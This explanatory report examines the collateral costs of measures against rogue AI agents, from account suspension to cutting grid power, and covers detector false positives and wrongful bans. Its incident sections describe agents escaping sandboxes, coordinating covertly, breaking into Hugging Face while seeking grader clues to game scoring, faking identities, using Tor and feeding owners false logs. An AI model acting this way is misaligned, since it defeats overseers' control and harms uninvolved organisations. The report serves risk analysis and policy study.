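# Collateral costs and public tolerance of drastic measures against rogue AI

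## Drastic measures against rogue AI and who would pay for them

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer, its operator and any other human. Most of the concern is about agents, which are programs built on a large language model that carry out long tasks by running commands, browsing the web and using online accounts. A rogue population is a group of many such agents that run on different machines and can copy themselves. Governments and companies could fight one narrowly, for instance by closing a single stolen account, or broadly, for instance by switching off a data centre. The broad actions count as drastic measures because whoever orders one expects it to harm legitimate users, businesses and services that had no part in the problem. This harm is the measure's collateral cost.

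Nobody has yet fought a large population of rogue AIs, so evidence about the costs comes mostly from campaigns against spam, piracy, fraud, malware and animal disease, and from governments that shut down the internet for other reasons. None of these is a close match. For example, police can arrest a spammer but not an AI, and a rogue AI could open an account with a new provider, which a cattle virus cannot do.

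### What a rogue agent needs to keep running

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the links between AI and cryptocurrency, describes two ways a population of rogue agents could begin: someone might release a self-copying agent on purpose, or an agent doing ordinary work might escape its test environment and replicate. The precautions available before then are fairly modest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists caps on an agent's computing resources, total spending and number of copies. Once a population is loose, no single party has the authority to shut it down everywhere, and attention turns to whatever the agents depend on.

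A rogue AI agent needs hardware to run on, which it would have to rent or break into. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described both routes in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). Either the agent pays for its own computing, or the people paying for it don't know the agent is there. In both cases, the original developer can't unplug it.

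Renting computing power requires an account, and accounts often require proof of identity. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treated this as a real barrier because models could not reliably pass cloud providers' identity checks. It also noted that models had shown an ability to persist against a shutdown only in certain laboratory tests. The barrier has looked weaker since then. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that agents had hacked into computers and copied themselves along a chain of machines in different places, which requires no identification. Later that year, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that an agent had invented several human identities while trying to get malicious code into a public software project, as recounted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not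 Going “Rogue”* (2026). Passing a cloud provider's document check is a different task, but it draws on the same skill at impersonation.

The third need is money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a study of whether agents could support themselves, counts model use, computing, storage and transaction fees among the running costs. An agent has no legal identity to show a bank, so it would probably hold cryptocurrency in a wallet it controlled and buy from services that accept it, some of which already exist. With enough income, it could also pay to run copies of itself, and losing any one copy would then matter little to the survival of the lineage.

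Finally, a rogue AI needs network access to reach its rented machines, any customers and its other copies. The agent in the AI Security Institute's test used Tor, a service that hides a user's address, to get round restrictions on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Each need suggests a measure. Providers can suspend accounts that look automated. Network operators can block the addresses agents work from. Governments can restrict cryptocurrency, order data centres to shut down or, at the extreme, cut off whole networks. But rogue agents would have almost no infrastructure of their own to attack. They would use the same kinds of cloud accounts as small businesses, the same addresses as unrelated websites and the same payment systems as people sending money abroad. Even Tor has many users who only want privacy.

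*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists the things an AI system requires, its "survival dependencies", as data centres, networks, power supply, factories and autonomous robots. Containment, on this account, means denying the system those things. But dormant copies could survive on scattered devices and restart when the authorities relax, so the restrictions have to stay in place until the threat is removed. A measure that people could bear for a day may therefore have to last for weeks, and its collateral cost grows with both its duration and its breadth.

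### From monitoring to the power grid

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues that Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published in October 2026, gives the clearest ordering of these options. It arranges them as a ladder of six rungs and gives a reason why each might fail.

| Rung | Action | Who would act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
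| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from the network; revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or access tokens that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
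| 5 | Compelled disconnection from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Many private parties must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| 6 | Cutting off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Cutting power comes last because it is, in the words of Colgan and colleagues, "the least precise and costliest" response. Responses become less precise as they escalate, but not steadily. Revoking one stolen credential affects almost nobody else. Shutting down a model affects nobody outside the laboratory if the model is a research prototype, but every customer if it is a commercial product. From the fourth rung on, the target is a building or a cable, and everything else that uses it goes down too.

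Officials would cut grid power only after the earlier steps had failed. Those steps could fail because the developer was unwilling or unable to act, because the agent had turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or because people could not agree quickly enough that control had been lost. Colgan and colleagues warn against treating these failures as independent. A capable system could cause all of them by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge.

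In one deliberately modest example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in a colocation centre, a building where many companies rent space for their servers. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, while feeding its owner false logs. A power cut would be most wanted in a middle-range case like this, where a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that someone can identify. But the other companies in the building would lose power too.

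The sixth rung looks much worse against a rogue population. Colgan and colleagues do not consider agents that can quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and they concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent moves faster than the authorities can find it and issue an order. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so a copy could hide in places that are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites where it was trained. The most expensive measure on the ladder therefore suits a single agent in a known place. Against a scattered population, a government would have to switch off many places at once without knowing whether it had found them all.

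Gruetzemacher considers more extreme emergencies and sorts the responses into three levels. The lowest relies on closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The middle level includes shutting down networks and denying access to computing. At the highest, governments switch off power and production, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an outcome that threatens humanity's existence. If leaders and the public believed the alternative was extinction, they might accept almost any sacrifice. Their reaction to the Brown scenario is harder to predict, because the danger is serious but the evidence is disputed, and the damage from acting comes first.

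### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

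OpenAI later let outside researchers examine the records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about the scoring program, rather than trying to steal answers. The agents had already worked out how to forge the answers, but they expected the program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

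On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the models and datasets its users rely on. The company did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and announced it the next day.

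This incident was contained, and there was no self-sustaining population of agents to eradicate. The agents ran commands on other companies' machines, but they existed only as long as the test runs that OpenAI had launched. When many runs ended on July 12, including those of the main coordinators, activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. On July 19, agents built on a different internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package store. This was a kind of persistence, but OpenAI had started those agents too. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in and breaking out, which have both happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical.

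Containment caused correspondingly little disruption for outsiders. OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and by July 23 reported that it had shut down all work with the model family and locked away the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. It reported no effect on its customers' data or on the availability of its products. OpenAI paused and delayed its own research, and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. These measures were all on the ladder's lower rungs, where the developer can shut down the model itself, but containment was still imperfect. In late June, OpenAI's on-call staff had traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the July shutdown, responders overlooked one version of the model until July 29.

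Many reports said the models "went rogue", a phrase several experts dislike. Techdirt calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ABC News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" inside sandboxes with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the affair negligence. They have a point about the cause, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that training had reinforced similar cheating. Still, nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and METR found statements in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

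Defining rogue AI by control avoids most of this dispute, because the definition implies nothing about motives or malice. The incident is a borderline case under that definition. No human directed the attack and OpenAI did not know of it for more than a week, yet the company could end it whenever it chose. The choice of wording still matters for who pays. A court can make a negligent developer pay, but if an AI population is no longer under its developer's control, there may be nobody to charge, and the cost of removing it then stays with whoever the measures affect.

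### Planned, mistaken and indirect costs

Some of the harm to those people would be planned. If a government cuts power to a whole region to stop the AI agents running there, the officials who sign the order know that homes and shops will lose electricity too. They can in principle warn people, set a time limit and arrange compensation.

Drastic measures can also harm innocent users by mistake, as when a provider suspends the wrong account. Hugging Face had a similar problem during its own emergency, when its responders tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked them because, as Hugging Face put it, the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, and used it on its own machines. The mistake did little harm because the company had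 a substitute, but a shopkeeper whose account is suspended may not have one. Better detection reduces such errors, but when rogue accounts are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more innocent users than guilty ones.

Indirect costs fall on people the measure does not directly affect. A hospital may keep its power and internet connection but lose a supplier whose ordering system ran in the data centre that closed. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, small businesses and government offices around the world, which ABC News cites as a sign of how much depends on a few providers. A deliberate shutdown would cause disruption through the same dependencies, but it would last until someone decided to lift it, whereas engineers began repairing the 2024 fault as soon as they found it. Indirect costs are the hardest to estimate beforehand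 because few organisations know all their suppliers' suppliers.

A single order can cause all three kinds of harm. Cutting the power to a colocation centre shuts down the other tenants' servers by design. The order may also turn out to have targeted the wrong building, and the tenants' customers lose services they did not know were hosted there.

This section covers the harm each measure would do and who would accept that harm. The two are connected. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. Leaders have little agreed guidance for that decision. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

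Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, describe a class of incidents that people could contain, though potentially at great cost. Whether anyone would contain them depends on tolerance, meaning how much collateral cost a public, government or company will bear, and for how long, before it demands an end to the measure. If removing a rogue AI population would cost more than those in charge will ever accept, the population has reached entrenchment, meaning it stays even though the means to remove it exist.

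## Why searching for rare rogue accounts catches many innocent ones

To suspend a rogue agent's account, a cloud provider or payment company must first find it among millions of legitimate ones. The company would normally use a detector, a program that scores each account for suspicious behaviour and flags those above a threshold. Some flags will be wrong, and the share that are wrong grows as rogue accounts become rarer.

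A detector's detection rate is the share of rogue accounts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that it flags. A provider can estimate both by running the detector on accounts whose status it already knows. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are rogue. It matters more than either rate to a customer who has just lost an account, and it depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all accounts that are rogue.

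Suppose a provider has N accounts, and call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f. There are b × N rogue accounts, of which the detector flags d × b × N. There are (1 − b) × N legitimate accounts, of which it flags f × (1 − b) × N. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

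Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the 99% of sick people who do. Most people guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

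### An invented example with 100 million accounts

If a provider has 100 million accounts and rogue agents run 10,000 of them, the base rate is 0.01%. The provider can choose between a cautious detector and an aggressive one.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Rogue accounts suspended | Innocent accounts suspended | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30% | 0.01% | 3,000 | about 10,000 | about 23% |
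| Aggressive | 60% | 0.5% | 6,000 | about 500,000 | about 1.2% |

The aggressive detector finds twice as many rogue accounts but wrongly suspends 50 times as many customers. Its false-positive rate of 0.5% applies to 99.99 million innocent customers, so it wrongly suspends about 500,000 of them.

Axelsson found the same pattern in a hypothetical computer network that produced a million log records a day and suffered two break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowered that share only to 58%. The false-positive rate matters much more than the detection rate when nearly everything the detector examines is innocent.

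### Where to set the threshold

Which detector is better depends on the harm that a missed agent does compared with a wrongful suspension. If M is the harm from one missed rogue agent and W the harm from one wrongful suspension, then:

expected cost = N × [b × (1 − d) × M + (1 − b) × f × W]

In the example, switching from the cautious to the aggressive detector catches 3,000 more agents but wrongly suspends about 490,000 more customers, or roughly 163 for each extra agent caught. The switch is worthwhile only if a missed agent does more than 163 times the harm of a wrongful suspension. If a missed agent does less than about three times that harm, the provider would do better to use neither detector.

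The same reasoning gives a rule for a single account. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, set out the standard result, which in this notation is to suspend an account when the probability that it is rogue is at least:

p* = W / (W + M)

If a missed agent does 99 times the harm of a wrongful suspension, the threshold is 1%, so the provider should suspend accounts that are 99% likely to be innocent. Banks do something similar. Elkan points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) that refusing a large credit card payment can be rational even when the payment is probably legitimate.

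The formula is harder to use against rogue AI than against card fraud. A bank knows the size of each payment, but nobody knows M for an agent that can copy itself, because missing one agent may also mean missing its descendants. W varies too, since a suspension could waste a hobbyist's afternoon or put a small company out of business. The formula also needs a roughly accurate probability for each account. Elkan shows how to correct a detector's probabilities when the base rate changes, but the method assumes that rogue and legitimate accounts each still look as they did when the detector was trained.

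### Why rogue agents are hard to tell apart

That assumption would probably fail. Many AI agents that browse the web use an ordinary browser, and some run on their owner's computer at home. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) explain in *FP-Agent* that neither the network address nor the browser's description of itself then distinguishes the agent from a person.

Legitimate customers also use agents. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, reports that 0.2% of 9.8 million website visitors in a 30-day period were AI agents browsing for someone. The data come from Packer's own detection service, whose customers tend to have bot problems, so other sites may differ. If legitimate agents ran 0.2% of the accounts in the example, they would run 200,000 accounts, compared with 10,000 rogue ones. A detector that flagged every AI agent and no humans would still have a precision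 below 5%.

The number of legitimate agents is growing quickly. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites an estimate by the security firm HUMAN that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose by 7,851% in a year. Blocking them all would directly cost businesses money. Packer cites a Microsoft study in which a quarter of agent sessions reached a checkout page.

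A rogue agent differs from a legitimate one in who controls it, and its behaviour may not reveal that. For example, it can be hard to tell who controls an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) recounts that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that an early analysis found human and AI authorship "fundamentally ambiguous". According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), harmful posts there don't necessarily show an agent acting on its own, since a human can configure an agent to spam or manipulate others.

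Developers of detectors would also have few confirmed rogue agents to learn from. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes decoy servers that recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts over about three months in 2024 and only eight possible AI agents, or about one per million attempts. AI hacking has become far more common since, but developers would still need examples of agents outside human control, and those hardly exist.

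Finally, a rogue population could adapt to detection, as spammers have always done when platforms caught them. It could note which copies lost their accounts and change the behaviour of the rest. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) reports tests on social media bots in which text designed to fool detectors cut their accuracy by up to 48%, although a combination of several models was still 86% accurate.

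### How accurate detectors have been

The best-known warning comes from research on Twitter. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer, then the most popular tool among social scientists for finding automated accounts. They chose accounts that a human could easily classify, including members of the US Congress and the German parliament as well as openly labelled bots, and collected scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019.

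Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then weighted the sample so that 15% of accounts were bots, a common estimate for Twitter at the time. At a threshold that earlier researchers had used, 59% of the accounts the tool flagged were bots, and it missed about 80% of the bots. When the human accounts were German politicians, only 24% of the flagged accounts were bots, and the tool missed about 90% of the bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked 27 politicians whom the tool had flagged and found only one with any sign of automation. Most of the others had been inactive. Scores also changed over time, and 7.4% of the German politicians crossed the threshold at least once during the three months.

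These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 2.5% for the full sample. At the base rate in the invented example, fewer than one in a thousand of the tool's flags would be correct. Botometer's developers released a better version in 2020, and the study is mainly of historical interest, but the same arithmetic applies to newer tools.

*TRACE-Bot* (2026), for instance, describes a detector for social media bots that run on language models. It was 98.5% accurate on one collection of accounts and 97.5% on another. The precision and detection rate for the better result imply that about half the accounts were bots and that the detector wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the humans. If it performed equally well on the 100 million accounts, it would catch nearly all the rogue ones but also suspend about 1.8 million innocent customers, and only about 0.6% of the suspended accounts would be rogue.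 Other methods do worse even on curated data. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026), La Gatta and colleagues asked a language model to pick out bots in a standard Twitter collection. It found 62% of them, and 73% of the accounts it flagged were bots.

Studies of AI agents on websites report much better results, at least in the laboratory. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors to distinguish humans from conventional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which the AI model Claude operated a browser. Three of the four classified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category and retrained the detectors, detection became perfect, even when agents replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements. The agents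 were detectable because the software that controlled the browser doesn't produce the same stream of small events as a physical mouse. The study did not test agents that simulate a mouse at the level of the operating system, which might not leave this trace.

Wang and colleagues compared seven commercial and open-source agents with 56 university students on a purpose-built website. Their classifier told the agents from the students almost perfectly using typing, scrolling and mouse movement, because the agents typed far faster and their pointers jumped straight to each target. But its combined score for precision and detection fell from nearly 1 to as low as 0.63 on a type of task missing from its training data. Adding technical details of the browser kept the score above 0.93. Cloudflare's free bot-blocking tool fully stopped only one of the seven agents, and that agent probably identified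 itself.

Neither study tested enough people to show a false-positive rate low enough for a search of 100 million accounts. Choudhary and colleagues had about 154 human sessions in each test, and Wang and colleagues had about 110. By a statistical rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes on n people could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 3/n. For these studies, that limit is 2% to 3%, at least 200 times the cautious detector's rate of 0.01%. To demonstrate that lower rate, researchers would have to test about 30,000 people who resemble a real service's customers, without a single error.

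Detectors perform worse on live websites. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detector errors caused soft blocks, which stop short of a ban, on 7% to 15% of real traffic. Most sites seem to make the opposite error and let bots through. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that 65.3% of 21,491 sites admitted all ten automated visitors in a test by DataDome, a company that sells bot protection. A website may reasonably tolerate most bots, but a government hunting rogue agents would press it to tighten its threshold.

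### What a second check adds

A provider can improve precision by checking flagged accounts again before suspending them. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the rogue accounts and wrongly confirms 1% of the legitimate ones. Applying it to the aggressive detector's 506,000 flags would leave 5,400 rogue accounts and about 5,000 innocent ones to suspend, raising precision from 1.2% to about 52%. That is 2,400 more rogue accounts than the cautious detector catches alone, and half as many innocent ones. Applying the second check to the cautious detector's flags would leave 2,700 rogue accounts and only about 100 innocent ones, a precision of 96%.

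These gains require the checks to be independent: a legitimate customer who fails one must be no more likely than other legitimate customers to fail the other. Two detectors that both look for fast typing would tend to flag the same innocent people. If the second check wrongly confirmed half of the innocent accounts flagged by the first, instead of 1%, precision would rise only to about 2%. A better second check would use a different kind of evidence. For example, Reworr's decoy servers issued hidden instructions that a language model might follow and measured how quickly the visitor responded. Such a test could separate agents from people, but the provider would still have to work out which agents were rogue.

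Human review can draw on more varied evidence, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend it, but it is slow. At ten minutes per account, 1,000 reviewers would need more than ten working days to check the aggressive detector's list and a little over two hours to check the cautious detector's. Reviewers may also lose concentration when about 99 in 100 cases are innocent. Drawing on studies of industrial control rooms, Axelsson expected most operators to stop trusting an alarm that was wrong even half the time.

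Automated checks are faster. The classifier that Wang and colleagues built needed one to three minutes of activity to reach its best accuracy. But it relies on watching someone use a web page, and an agent that rents servers through a programming interface doesn't need to open one. Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, published in 2008, proposed waiting-time policies for responding to a detector's signals, because acting on every alarm was too costly when hackers were rare.

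Waiting is riskier against software that copies itself. If accounts stay open during a two-week review, rogue agents can use that time to earn money, open new accounts and move elsewhere. If the provider suspends every flagged account before reviewing it, the agents lose access at once, but so do half a million customers, some of whom will wait the full two weeks to get back in.

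## Wrongful account suspensions and who bears them

Providers rarely discover their own wrongful suspensions, so the customer usually has to prove the mistake. The process is similar at cloud providers, AI companies and benefits agencies. A detector flags the account, software suspends it, and the provider notifies the customer. The customer appeals, and the provider restores the account or upholds the ban, ideally after a person reviews the case.

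Providers do not always promise each of these steps. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes a mix of automated detection and human review, but says only that staff "may review" flagged content and that the company "may notify" the user. Meanwhile, the customer loses whatever depended on the account. A small business on a cloud service could lose its website, sales and records. Anyone who uses the account to sign in to other services may lose access to those as well.

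The best-documented mass errors come from American unemployment insurance, where two states used software to look for fraud and later learned how many of the people it flagged were innocent. As in a search for rogue agents, the software screened a huge number of mostly legitimate users, and those it flagged had to prove their innocence. But benefit fraud is far more common than rogue accounts are likely to be, and a fraudulent claim cannot copy itself while officials check it.

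### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a program that looked for discrepancies between benefit claims and the wages employers reported. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, with a deadline of 10 days online or 14 days on paper. If the person didn't answer in time, it recorded deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even when the person denied intending fraud. The agency then demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that sum. If the person didn't appeal within 30 days, it could seize tax refunds and take money from wages.

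Many people learned of the accusation only after the appeal deadline. The agency wrote to Kristen Mendyk at her old address, then collected nearly $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. Mendyk admitted misreporting her earnings but said it was a mistake. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had stopped claiming benefits and rarely read the agency's messages, received a bill for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

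Appealing on time did not stop the collection either. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman promptly protested a $19,910 bill in December 2014, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It cleared him at the end of September, almost ten months after the bill, and returned the money.

The most quoted figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93% of the time, comes from a review of only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state had reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965.

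Michigan's Talent Investment Agency reported the results of a fuller review in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017). The review covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The agency added that most of these people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS had therefore often flagged claims with real problems but mislabeled them as fraud. A search for rogue agents could make a similar mistake if it correctly detected automation but wrongly inferred that nobody controlled it.

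The lower figure for cases that reached an investigator suggests that human review helped, although those cases may have differed from the start. Staff could decide cases using the same rules as the software, so their review was not an independent check. One of the state's contractors had recommended that an examiner review each automated decision. It also proposed requiring a manager's approval whenever an examiner disagreed with the computer, which would have made it easier to agree.

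The people accused of fraud suffered most of the harm. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes foreclosures, repossessed cars, bankruptcies and credit checks that people were still failing years later. The state gained money at first. Michigan Public reported that the fund holding fraud penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators had just used $10 million of it to help balance the budget. An agency in that position has little financial reason to look for its own mistakes.

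### California's frozen claims

Facing a wave of identity fraud during the pandemic, California's Employment Development Department made the mistake of suspending a large batch of claims all at once at the end of 2020. ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts* described claimants who had gone at least a month without benefits. All of them had to verify their identities again, and the rush to do so caused further delays.

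The *LAO Report Overview* (2022), from the state's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, the Legislative Analyst's Office, estimated that 1.1 million claims were frozen. It found that more than 600,000 workers with legitimate claims eventually got them unfrozen, after weeks of missed payments. More than half of the frozen claims were therefore legitimate. The true share may be higher, because some eligible people probably gave up or found work before they could complete verification.

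This is one of the few cases where the false-positive rate can also be estimated. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2021) reported that the department screened nearly 10 million claims and flagged 1.4 million, somewhat more than the later count of frozen claims. If at least 600,000 of the flags were wrong, the screen wrongly flagged at least 6% of legitimate claims, which is at least 12 times the rate of the aggressive detector in the invented example of 100 million accounts.

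In another mass error, the department denied 3.4 million workers for failing to send documents by post at a time when it could not process its own mail. About 200,000 appealed, and the appeals board sided with 78% of them.

### Mistaken bans at Meta and the AI companies

Online platforms have published much less about their errors. In 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, in some cases after accusing them of child sexual exploitation. Meta acknowledged a technical error that affected Facebook groups but denied a wider rise in wrongful bans. BBC News found that some users got their accounts back only after its reporters contacted the company. The complaints show that wrongful bans happened and how badly they hurt users, but not how common they were.

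OpenAI has admitted to wrongly suspending accounts at least once. On June 5, 2026, it reported in its status log that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It declared the problem resolved after 2 hours and 42 minutes, according to a copy of the log in Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). A provider can restore accounts that quickly only if it has kept their contents. Such fixes may not reach every affected user, though. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, rvarella asked why appeals were still failing after a bug the week before. A reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts and told anyone still locked out to open a support ticket.

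In November 2026, many more ChatGPT users reported sudden bans, including subscribers who paid $200 a month. One user said that OpenAI had linked their account to one it had closed earlier, which the user denied owning, and had rejected their appeal in about an hour. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 described this case in *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) and noted that OpenAI had not explained the bans or said how many people were affected. Some of the bans may have been justified.

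Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months. No AI Lockout, a campaign site that collects the company's data, lists 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for that earlier period. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to nearly 11%, while bans rose almost eightfold. Looser detection could explain both changes, but so could better review of appeals or a different mix of banned accounts.

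OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child safety reports but none for bans, appeals or reversals. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge certain decisions through a company's internal complaints system or an outside dispute body, and requires companies to report on both. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company files warnings under the category for suspending service, and that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. Dividing successful complaints by "suspensions" would therefore not give the share of suspended users who were innocent. OpenAI also cautions that the figures may not be comparable between companies.

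### Why a reversal rate is not a false-positive rate

The 11% rate from Anthropic's figures is not a false-positive rate, and neither is the 0.4% that results from dividing reversals by all bans. Both leave out the legitimate accounts that the company never flagged.

The number of wrongful bans is also unknown. If R is the number of reversals, a the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and s the share of their appeals that succeed, then:

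wrongful bans = R / (a × s)

If every reversal was correct, and every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes. If only a fifth of them appealed and half of those won, it made 420,000. If the company had 100 million legitimate accounts, its false-positive rate would be about 0.04% in the first case and 0.4% in the second, and the published figures are equally consistent with both.

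Michigan's experience suggests that the share of wrongly accused people who appeal can be very small. Appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, while the later review reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. A count of successful appeals would have missed all of these reversals. People didn't appeal because they never saw the notice, didn't understand it or had missed the deadline, none of which indicates guilt.

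A high reversal rate can also mislead, by making mistakes seem more common than they are. The Californians who appealed over missing documents won 78% of the time, but they were only about 6% of those denied, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Their appeals prove about 156,000 mistakes. Applying the same percentage to all 3.4 million denials would give 2.7 million, but that is a guess, because nobody examined the cases of people who didn't appeal.

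A company could estimate the share of its bans that were wrong much more accurately by following Michigan's example and reviewing bans that nobody appealed. A random sample of a few thousand would be enough. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's transparency page includes such an audit.

### Who is most exposed to mistakes

Those pages also don't show which kinds of users a company wrongly bans. The evidence is mostly complaints, which overrepresent people who speak up and which outsiders can rarely verify. Still, the complaints suggest who is at risk.

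The strongest evidence concerns people who cannot easily prove who they are. California denied benefits over documents that people may well have sent, and Michigan penalised people who had moved house or stopped checking an online account. Anyone without a stable address, a current identity card or reliable internet access would have similar trouble with a cloud provider's checks.

People who share accounts or connections may also be at greater risk. The technology outlet 机器之心, in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), gathered user reports of the November bans and found complaints concentrated among shared and team accounts, resold credits, student accounts and subscriptions from low-price countries such as Turkey and Egypt. Some of those users had probably broken OpenAI's rules, but others said they had used the service normally. One user in the 凤凰网科技 report guessed that connecting through privacy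 services in several regions had triggered the ban. The same problem occurs on a larger scale when a government blocks shared internet addresses.

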